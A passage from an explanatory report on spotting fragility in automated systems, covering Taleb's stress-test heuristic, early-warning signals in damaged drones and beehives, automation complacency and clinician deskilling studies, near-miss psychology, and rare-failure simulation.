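| 70 | 0.033 | 0.0010 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.0033 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.0333 |

As the load rises from 50 to 90 cases a day, the average time becomes five times as long, while H becomes about 165 times as large. At 100 cases a day, the backlog grows without limit. If referrals rise by one a day each week, a manager who notices the rise in H at 90 cases a day has ten weeks to act. A small change is enough to cause the failure. A lender with 10,000 applications a day would reach 100 referrals if the share its software refers rose from 0.9% to 1%, which drift could easily cause.

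In this example, the manager could get the same warning by noticing that the team is 90% busy. H is more useful when nobody knows a system's capacity but the operator can vary the workload in a simulator or a live trial. A live trial would have to run for weeks, because a queue this close to its limit takes that long to settle at its new average.

Calculating H from the delay can also hide fragility. Reviewers who see a backlog may hurry, which keeps the delay short but lets more bad decisions through. H would then be close to zero, and the manager would conclude that the team was coping. The share of bad decisions that nobody stops, the middle term in Srivastava and Sah's formula, would be a better outcome to test, but the lender would have to plant cases with known errors to measure it.

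### What the method can miss

H describes a model of the system, so its accuracy depends on the kind of error in the model. If the model is wrong by a constant amount, or by an amount proportional to the shock, the error cancels out of H. If the model has the wrong curvature, H is wrong too. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that H can be too high or too low when the tail of a distribution behaves differently from the rest. The comparison with a child's height makes H seem slightly more reliable than it is, because H measures whether growth is speeding up, and small errors matter more for that. An error of 0.035 points in Bank 1's central result would be enough to hide its fragility.

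Some of the curvature may come from the modeller's assumptions. In the bank study, Taleb and colleagues assumed, based on evidence, that a bank's borrowing costs rise faster as its capital runs low. This assumption is sensible, but it makes weak banks look fragile by construction. Taleb and colleagues suggest that unexpected curvature may be a real feature of the bank or a sign that the model needs work.

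A model can also fail when the tester makes the shock too large. If the manager of the review team changes arrivals by 15 instead of 5, the queue formula gives an average time of −0.2 days at 105 arrivals, which is meaningless. A spreadsheet would still use that number and give an H of −0.18, which looks like the opposite of fragility.

Taleb and Douady admit that H can't detect a variable that the model leaves out. They argue that this matters less than it seems because models usually contain too many variables. Dexia's test is evidence against that argument because it left out a euro-area default.

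Some systems have a cliff, a point where they suddenly stop working, and tests just short of it may not reveal it. Suppose an automated lender loses $1 million for each 1% fall in house prices until the fall reaches 21%, when its funders withdraw and it collapses. Tests at 10%, 15% and 20% give losses of $10 million, $15 million and $20 million, so H is zero. A test at 25% would find the cliff, but the tester needs a reason to go that far, or an automated search for scenarios that cause failure.

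A system that has already collapsed can look as if it benefits from variation. If a firm has $10 million of capital left after a 10% fall in prices and nothing left after a 15% or 20% fall, H is +$5 million, because the firm has no more capital to lose when the fall goes from 15% to 20%. Testers therefore have to read H together with the result in the original scenario. Bank 6 is less fragile than Bank 3, but it still lost 15 points of capital in that scenario.

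### Untested rankings and the price of safety

Nobody appears to have checked whether systems with worse values of H went on to fail more often. Outsiders can't check this for the 12 banks without their names. Taleb and Douady say that their method "outperforms stress testing" and other common measures of risk, but they offer mathematics and examples, with no comparison on data. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), calls the heuristics "effective", but its account of them includes no such comparison either. The method's rates of missed failures and false alarms are therefore unknown. These works also don't show that a supervisor or a bank acted on a value of H. The IMF working paper makes a more modest claim, that H could accompany ordinary stress tests and show when a tester should investigate further, and the bank study is enough to support that use.

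Even a correct H only ranks systems and doesn't give the chance that any of them will fail. Taleb and Douady note that the ranking can also change with the threshold for serious loss, so one system may be more fragile than another to moderate losses but less fragile to extreme ones. Taleb argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that people do better to limit the harm from rare events than to calculate how likely they are, because such estimates are so unreliable.

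But limiting harm costs money. Eric Falkenstein's Falkenblog post *Taleb mishandles fragility* (2012) makes this objection about financial options, some of which protect investors against large price movements. It argues that such protection always has a price, that people have usually paid too much for it, and that buying it has been a losing strategy. The objection is about what to do about fragility, not whether H can detect it, but it does apply to the review team. Enough extra staff to clear 110 cases a day would halve the average time at 90 arrivals and reduce H by nine-tenths. To decide whether that is worth the wages, the lender needs to know how often it will get 95 or 100 referrals in a day, which H doesn't measure.

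## Flight experiments on warning signals before loss of control

Repeating a stress test requires a model of the system or permission to vary the load on a live one, but looking for critical slowing down requires only ordinary readings. Small disturbances happen all the time, so an observer can use those readings to tell whether the system is taking longer to recover.

### How slow recovery shows in the readings

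A simple model of a system that keeps correcting itself is

x(t+1) = k x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, such as a drone's tilt away from level, and k is the share of that distance left after one time step. If k is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. Halving takes nearly seven steps if k is 0.9, and 69 if k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, disturbances no longer fade.

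An observer who doesn't know k can estimate it. Each reading contains a share k of the one before, so successive readings grow more alike as k rises. Their correlation, the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals k in this model. The fluctuations also get larger. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance V of the readings satisfies V = k²V + 1, which gives

V = 1/(1 − k²)

This is 1.3 at k = 0.5, 5.3 at k = 0.9 and 50 at k = 0.99, so most of the increase comes as k gets close to 1. Variance also rises when the noise gets stronger, for example on a windy day. In this model, autocorrelation doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, so it is the better guide to recovery.

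In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed such statistics as general early-warning signals. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos et al.) describes them as a generic tool for many kinds of system.

### 247 flights with damaged propellers

In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues tested the idea on drones by damaging their propellers one at a time. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

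The main drone flew itself, with a controller that corrected the rotor speeds 1,000 times a second. A damaged propeller makes the drone vibrate. The sensors pick up the vibration and the controller overcorrects, which makes the vibration worse. Up to a point, the controller compensates well enough to hide the damage. At 10% damage, the drone followed its course about as closely as an undamaged one. At about 30%, it consistently lost control and climbed away. On demanding flights, this sometimes happened at 15%.

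The results cover 247 flights of about a minute each, at 0%, 10% and 15% damage. None of the flights ended in a crash. The drone hovered, flew circles or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. Afterwards, the researchers calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed in 0.6-second windows. They took the median for each rotor on each flight, which gave 988 readings.

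A randomly chosen reading from a flight at 10% damage had a 0.59 probability of being higher than one from a healthy flight, where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.76. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the researchers treated the four readings from each flight as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

These differences between groups of flights are real, but a single reading is not a reliable sign of damage. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set at a level that 5% of healthy readings exceed would catch about 26% of readings at 15% damage. At 10% damage it would catch about 9%, not much more than the false alarm rate. To catch 95% of cases with the same rate of false alarms, a monitor would have to average about 11 independent readings at 15% damage and more than 100 at 10%.

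A monitor that must react within a second has even less data. A 0.6-second window holds 300 speed measurements. If they follow the simple model with k near 0.5, the estimate of k from that window has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly twice the typical shift of 0.027 seen at 15% damage.

The researchers made detection harder than it had to be. Most of the rise came from the damaged rotor, but they pooled data from all four rotors because an operator often wouldn't know which one was damaged. They also left out flights that ended in a crash, which may have had the strongest warning signals.

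The readings also showed a weakness caused by the drone's layout. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.83 for the rear rotors and 0.70 for the front ones, most likely because the battery sits towards the back and the rear rotors work harder. A second drone, with a different controller, could still hover at 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage, but it was much further from failure than the first drone at the same level of damage.

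### Forecasting a loss of control

In the July 2026 follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues used recordings of four drones that did lose control, 91 times in total. Most of these losses of control happened during a manoeuvre in which the drone spins at up to 2,000 degrees a second, starts to wobble and tips past 90 degrees.

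The program takes recent autocorrelation readings over several windows of different lengths. It compares them with readings from healthy flights and with values near 1, where, in theory, the drone loses stability. High values fill the shorter windows first, so the delay between the windows' alarms shows how quickly the drone is approaching failure.

The program warned of loss of control up to 0.9 seconds ahead, and an average of 0.44 seconds ahead on the smallest drone. The researchers consider that enough time to recover, since this drone's controller acts 4,000 times a second. But they worked from recordings, so no controller acted on the warnings.

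On one drone, the program caught all 34 losses of control and gave false alarms on two of 11 ordinary flights. With nearly the same settings, it also caught all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones. It gave a false alarm on one of 13 ordinary flights by one of them and on the only ordinary flight by the other. That last alarm followed violent oscillations in rotor speed, which often led to an uncontrolled climb on that drone, so the flight was arguably a near miss. The predicted times were less accurate on these two drones, off by an average of about 3 seconds on one and 0.7 seconds on the other.

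Four false alarms in 25 ordinary flights is a high rate, though 25 flights give only a rough estimate. At that rate, if one flight in 1,000 ended in loss of control, there would be about 160 false alarms for each true one. An operator who grounded the drone at every alarm would soon switch the monitor off. But the false alarms could be tolerable if the controller responded to each one only by flying more gently for a second.

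The program did almost as well when the researchers replaced its data on past failures with an assumed range of 0.9 to 1. This is useful where failures are rare, because an operator may have no examples to learn from.

### Calm tests and hard tests

In the September 2026 follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues show how a performance figure can stay normal while stability declines. They simulated a controller that balances a pendulum upright on a moving cart. They strengthened the force that pulls the pendulum over and ran 100 simulations at each strength.

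| Strength of the pull (normal = 1) | Average error in angle (thousandths of a radian) | Median autocorrelation | Pendulum fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 10.3 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 544 | not applicable | 98% |

At twice the normal pull, the average error is no larger than at half the normal pull, but the autocorrelation has already risen. Someone who watched only the error would notice nothing until the pull reached 2.5, shortly before the pendulum starts to fall.

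The results were less clear in real flights. When one rotor had lost about 14.5% of its thrust, five hovering flights looked no different from five healthy ones. The loss showed only when the drone flew a figure of eight, which is harder. A check in easy conditions can therefore miss a weakness that shows up in harder ones. At a 21.5% loss, the hovering flights did look different, and of the five figure-of-eight flights, three crashed and two included uncontrolled climbs.

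### What a rise doesn't reveal

In the original experiment, van Beers and colleagues acknowledged that a rise is meaningful only when compared with healthy readings. If a new drone is already close to instability, it may fail before its readings change noticeably. The signal can justify an inspection, but it doesn't show how far away the failure is or what is causing it, so the mechanic still has to find the fault.

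A system's speed of recovery and its distance from failure are partly independent. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) gives an example in which recovery time roughly doubles between two settings, while the gap between the system's normal state and the boundary it must cross to escape shrinks by half. If that gap is narrow, a system can recover quickly from small pushes and still fail after one large push. Finding out how large a push it can take requires a stress test.

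### Ten beehives

The same statistics can perform much worse outside the laboratory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines temperature records from ten honey-bee hives in northern Italy. Five of the colonies became infested with mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

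The researchers scored each signal as in the drone study, by the chance that a collapsing hive ranks above a surviving one. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 with daily temperatures and 0.38 with readings every 20 minutes. Variance scored 0.32 and 0.53 respectively. A fall in average temperature scored higher than both, at 0.57 and 0.66, but all these figures are rough because they come from ten hives.

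Even the fall in temperature was a poor warning signal. At the threshold the researchers chose as the best compromise, daily temperatures triggered the alarm in all five healthy hives but in only three of the five that collapsed. The 20-minute readings triggered it in all ten hives.

The theory may still apply to bees, since simulated colonies recover more slowly as they approach collapse. But a simulated year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant signal, however frequent the readings. In a 27-year simulation, the signal took about 1,600 days to become detectable, while mites can destroy a colony in one or two years. By comparison, a one-minute flight yields 30,000 speed measurements per rotor, and the machine reacts in a fraction of a second. The rotor speeds are also part of the feedback that fails, whereas temperature is only an indirect sign of a colony's strength.

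### Missed failures, false alarms and hindsight

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that when readings mostly reflect stable parts of a system, the warning signal may stay hidden until very near the transition. Suppose each reading is the sum of a stable quantity, with k fixed at 0.5, and a tenth of a second quantity that is losing stability. As k for the second quantity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its variance nearly quadruples, but the variance of the readings rises by only 3%. Even when k reaches 0.99, the readings' variance is only 36% above its starting value. An operator therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

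Some apparent false alarms may be correct warnings of a different change. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports that about 78% of maths students who showed an early signal went on to have a major change in their grades. Slowing recovery suggests that a change is coming but not in which direction, so a student who is about to improve could set off the same alarm as one who is about to drop out. The 78% is reassuring only if major grade changes were less common among students without a signal.

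Research that looks only at past collapses makes warning signals seem more reliable than they are. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, and only the comparison with healthy hives showed that this was weak evidence of a coming collapse. Suppose 5% of systems collapse in a year, and a signal rises before 80% of collapses but also in half of the systems that survive. Someone who studied only the collapsed systems would conclude that the signal works 80% of the time, but an operator who sees it rise faces only about an 8% chance of collapse.

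Chance can also produce the signal. If an unlucky run of pushes in one direction makes a stable system collapse, the readings just beforehand will tend to resemble each other, even though its recovery never slowed. The drone experiment largely avoids both problems, because the researchers chose the damage in advance and flew healthy drones for comparison.

### A claim that AI feedback loops collapse without warning

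Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that these signals can't work for a large class of AI systems. They study systems that reinforce whatever they already do most, such as a language model trained repeatedly on its own output. Let P(s) be the share of output that goes to option s, out of N options. Each round of training changes it to

new P(s) = (1 − β) × P(s)^α / (sum of P^α over all options) + β/N

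When α is above 1, common options become more common. β is the share of fresh material from outside, which the formula spreads evenly over the options. Once α exceeds 1/(1 − β), an even spread becomes unstable. In their main example, which has 50 options, about 82% of the output then ends up on one option, and entropy (a measure of diversity) falls by about 70%. They argue that because this drop is sudden, autocorrelation and variance stay finite up to the threshold and give no warning.

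Their proof of the threshold suggests otherwise. In it, each round multiplies a small deviation from an even spread by (1 − β)α. This factor corresponds to k and reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. In their example β is 0.003, so as α rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the variance of the deviations would rise from 1.3 to 5.1 and then 39 times that of the noise. Both statistics stay finite before the threshold, as they do in the simple model whenever k is below 1.

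Proverbio and colleagues explain that slowing can also precede a sudden collapse, such as a saddle-node transition, in which a system jumps abruptly to another state. They say the same of transcritical transitions, the type Truong and Truong use in their appendix.

Part of the claim is more defensible. Entropy is a poor quantity to monitor because, near an even spread, it depends on the squares of the deviations, so small deviations hardly change it. It would be better to monitor the share of each option.

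Some systems may also start out beyond the threshold. Truong and Truong equate α with 1/T, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. For one well-known set of experiments on models trained on their own output, they put (1 − β)α between 1.06 and 1.36. Such a model is past the threshold from the first round, so there is no earlier period in which its recovery could slow. If the formula describes the model well, its developer could calculate this value before training. Truong and Truong tested their theory on a tiny language model with a 50-word vocabulary, and the collapse came about 15% above the predicted threshold. They tested the threshold, size and speed of the collapse, but don't appear to have measured autocorrelation before it.

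*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), another study of repeated training, reports that other measurements did give advance warning, changing before the usual test scores in both language models trained on their own text and image classifiers trained on their own labels. These changes may be unrelated to slowing recovery, but they are evidence that such collapses can be detected in advance.

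### Which automated systems fit the theory

Critical slowing down is worth looking for in a system that constantly corrects itself, weakens gradually and produces many readings while it weakens. A flight controller meets all three conditions.

The lender's review team from the previous section meets the first two. It can clear 100 cases a day, so a backlog of 20 extra cases takes 0.4 days to clear when 50 new cases arrive each day, two days when 90 arrive, and four days when 95 arrive. But a manager who records the backlog once each working day has only 50 readings after ten weeks. At k = 0.5, the standard error is then about 0.12, so the manager could easily miss a moderate rise.

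These warning signals don't apply to software that judges each case separately. A model that scores loan applications carries nothing over from one applicant to the next, so it has no disturbance to recover from. If its scores become more alike, the applicants have probably changed, which is drift in the inputs and needs a different kind of monitoring.

Code that never runs has no effect on the readings, so a dormant software fault leaves k unchanged until something activates it, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital. Van Beers and colleagues likewise expect no slowing before an immediate, catastrophic fault.

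## Studies of people who rely on automation

When a fault gives no early warning, an organisation depends on people to notice the failure and take over. But they can get worse at both while the automation works well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation for this after studying how people run industrial plants.

### Why dependable automation weakens its operators

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Those remaining tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

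Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, but after years of only watching may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. If so, a firm might not notice the problem until those staff retire.

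An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, an operator can't check each decision as it happens.

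Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the drone's controller did with a damaged propeller. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

### Experiments on monitoring and on pilots' skills

Bainbridge argues from earlier research and doesn't measure the size of these effects. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, measured the effect on attention in two experiments with 40 volunteers. In the first, the volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a simulated aircraft while software watched the gauges for faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the software missed. They caught 33% of these when the software's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low.

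In Srivastava and Sah's formula, that difference would raise the share of unstopped failures from 18% to 67%, nearly quadrupling the expected loss even though the software failed no more often. But the volunteers in the second experiment, who had only the gauges to watch, caught faults well whether or not reliability varied. Competing work, which an employer can change, was therefore part of the problem.

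The evidence on pilots' manual skills is mixed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more than total experience, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely. The study compared pilots with different jobs, so something other than practice may explain part of the gap.

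Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A test of hand-flying alone could therefore miss the more serious weakness.

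AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The quiz followed a single short task, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use.

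### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence from ordinary work comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

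*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

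| Centre | Detection rate without AI, before its arrival | Detection rate without AI, after its arrival | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study is observational, and other things changed at the same time.

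Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. However, they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

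Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only lost some unaided skill, we might expect the AI to make up for it. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain lower rates both with and without AI.

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the differences between centres, but it explains a fall in all four less well. The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which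 could be chance. Something that affected only a few doctors could therefore have caused much of the fall.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout the same months. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore lists seasonal variation and other trends over time among the possible explanations for the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

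The fall may also matter less for patients than it seems, because the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a letter about the study that doctors may be reallocating their skills (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate instead on exposing the whole bowel lining. They argued that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need without AI. In their reply to these and other critics, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

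The most similar later study did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between the rates before and after AI wasn't significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics.

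Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, outside that interval. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one is still possible.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and had time to recover their habits, which is why Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, where most of the Polish decline may have occurred. The Polish design is closer to the conditions a human fallback would face, because a sudden outage leaves people without a tool they used the day before.

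Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 endoscopists for three years at one Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

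A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the study wasn't randomised, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer, even though the researchers tried to match the groups.

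### Why people misread a lucky escape

Poor monitoring can continue for a long time if its consequences are usually harmless. People may even take those harmless outcomes as evidence that the system is safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who hadn't investigated a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one and failed in another. In a third, the flaw caused trouble, but the craft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. Participants rated the manager about as highly after this near-miss as after the success.

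In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover despite a possible storm. Those who knew that earlier missions had gone through similar conditions without damage were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the chance of damage.

A few near misses are weak evidence of safety. If one dangerous event in ten causes harm, there is a 59% chance that the first five will cause none. But those five events do show that the danger keeps recurring.

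How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who heard only that earlier storms had done no damage became less inclined to protect themselves. People who heard of signs that disaster had nearly happened, such as damage to a neighbour's property, became more inclined to do so.

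*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed airline data from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger. Near-miss reports should therefore record both what happened and what would have happened without luck.

### Measuring the fallback before it is needed

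One direct test is to plant errors among real cases and count how many reviewers catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average and the others scored 85%, even though all 44 had been trained to use AI.

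A lender could test its reviewers by adding loan applications with known errors to their queue, as long as it withdrew them before anyone received money. If the reviewers caught 85 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably be between 77% and 91%. But planting errors too often makes the reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

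Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer that plants test cases can reduce this problem by telling reviewers after each one that it was a test. Airport security software already notifies screeners this way after adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Drills reveal more when people don't know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly. Passing a scheduled drill may therefore show only that people remember the drill.

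Regularly working without the tool gives people practice and allows their unaided performance to be measured. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't feasible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule work with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, which may be feasible for a whole department but not for an individual doctor. If the AI helps patients, those examined without it also miss that benefit.

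Average takeover time can mislead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. Times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. If a car gives ten seconds' notice, nearly all drivers must respond within that time, whatever the average. Even if every driver met that limit in 20 independent drills, up to about 14% of takeovers could still be slower. Testers should also check how well drivers perform after taking over, since a driver can take the wheel before understanding the situation.

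### The automation-debt warning

These tests cost time and money, so a firm may prefer a figure it can calculate from its records. Automation debt, the measure that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues proposed in July 2026, is one such figure. For a process with several steps, it is

ρ = working time of the automated steps / working time of all steps

The warning appears when ρ reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires a human at some step. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues illustrate this rule with a loan process of five equally long steps: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching a credit record, assessing the risk and generating an offer. If software does all five, ρ is 1.00 and the warning appears. If regulation requires a human to supervise the risk assessment, ρ falls to 0.80, but the warning does not appear because the exception applies.

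If the lender keeps the same supervisor voluntarily, ρ is still 0.80, but the warning appears because no regulation requires the supervisor. The supervisor is equally able to take over in both cases, although a legal requirement may make it harder for the lender to remove them later.

A firm can still calculate ρ before it automates anything. But ρ measures how much work the software does, not how well people could replace it, so running monthly drills doesn't change a firm's ρ. The protocol also includes a yes-or-no question about whether a manual backup exists, but a written procedure that nobody has tried for years could count as a yes.

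No one has empirically validated the 80% threshold. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tested how sensitive their example decisions were to some of the protocol's other thresholds, but reported no such test for this one. Nobody knows how often the warning would be false, or how often a process below 80% would fail without a usable fallback. The laboratory has not finished its comparison with past decisions, which will cover outcomes such as lost knowledge, regulatory action and loss of trust. The researchers say that stronger evidence would require data from several institutions over at least five years. Validating the 80% figure would also require comparing processes above and below it and recording how well people coped when the automation stopped.

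## Searching for rare failures in simulation

An operator who must decide this year whether to trust a system can't wait five years for data on real failures. A computer can simulate years of operation in an afternoon, and nobody gets hurt when the system fails. But if failures are rare, even a fast simulator may never produce one unless the tester chooses conditions that make failure more likely.

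### Why random simulation misses rare failures

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in reality, and count the share of runs that end in failure. If the true chance of failure is p and the tester makes N runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(pN))

López and Azarbahram (2026) point out in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* that the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability p grows as 1/p. A relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 100,000 runs for a one-in-a-thousand failure and 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. At one second per run, 100 million runs take more than three years on a single computer. By the rule of three, even a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare takes about three million runs.

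### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions common and then corrects the results to account for that change. Suppose a self-driving car crashes only when a pedestrian steps out and a sensor glitches on the same trip. The two events are independent, each happens on one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes on 40% of the trips with both. The true chance of a crash is then 0.4 in a million per trip.

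1. The tester makes each condition occur in half of the simulated trips.
2. Out of 1,000 trips, about 250 have both conditions and about 100 end in a crash.
3. The tester gives each crash a weight, which is the true chance of its conditions divided by their chance in the simulation. Here the weight is (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 4 in a million.
4. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of trips. This is 100 × 0.000004/1,000, or 0.4 in a million.

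The standard error is about 10%. Random simulation would need about 280 million trips to do as well.

The method can also give a wrong answer with a small reported error. Suppose another fault makes the car crash on one in a million ordinary trips, meaning those with neither a pedestrian nor a glitch. The true risk is then 1.4 in a million. But only about 250 of the simulated trips are ordinary, so the tester will almost certainly miss this fault and still estimate the risk at about 0.4 in a million, with the same reported error of 10%.

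Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that choosing which conditions to make common can be difficult. One remedy is the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the choice over several rounds of simulation. It helps only if the early rounds come close enough to a failure to show how the choice should change.

### Subset simulation

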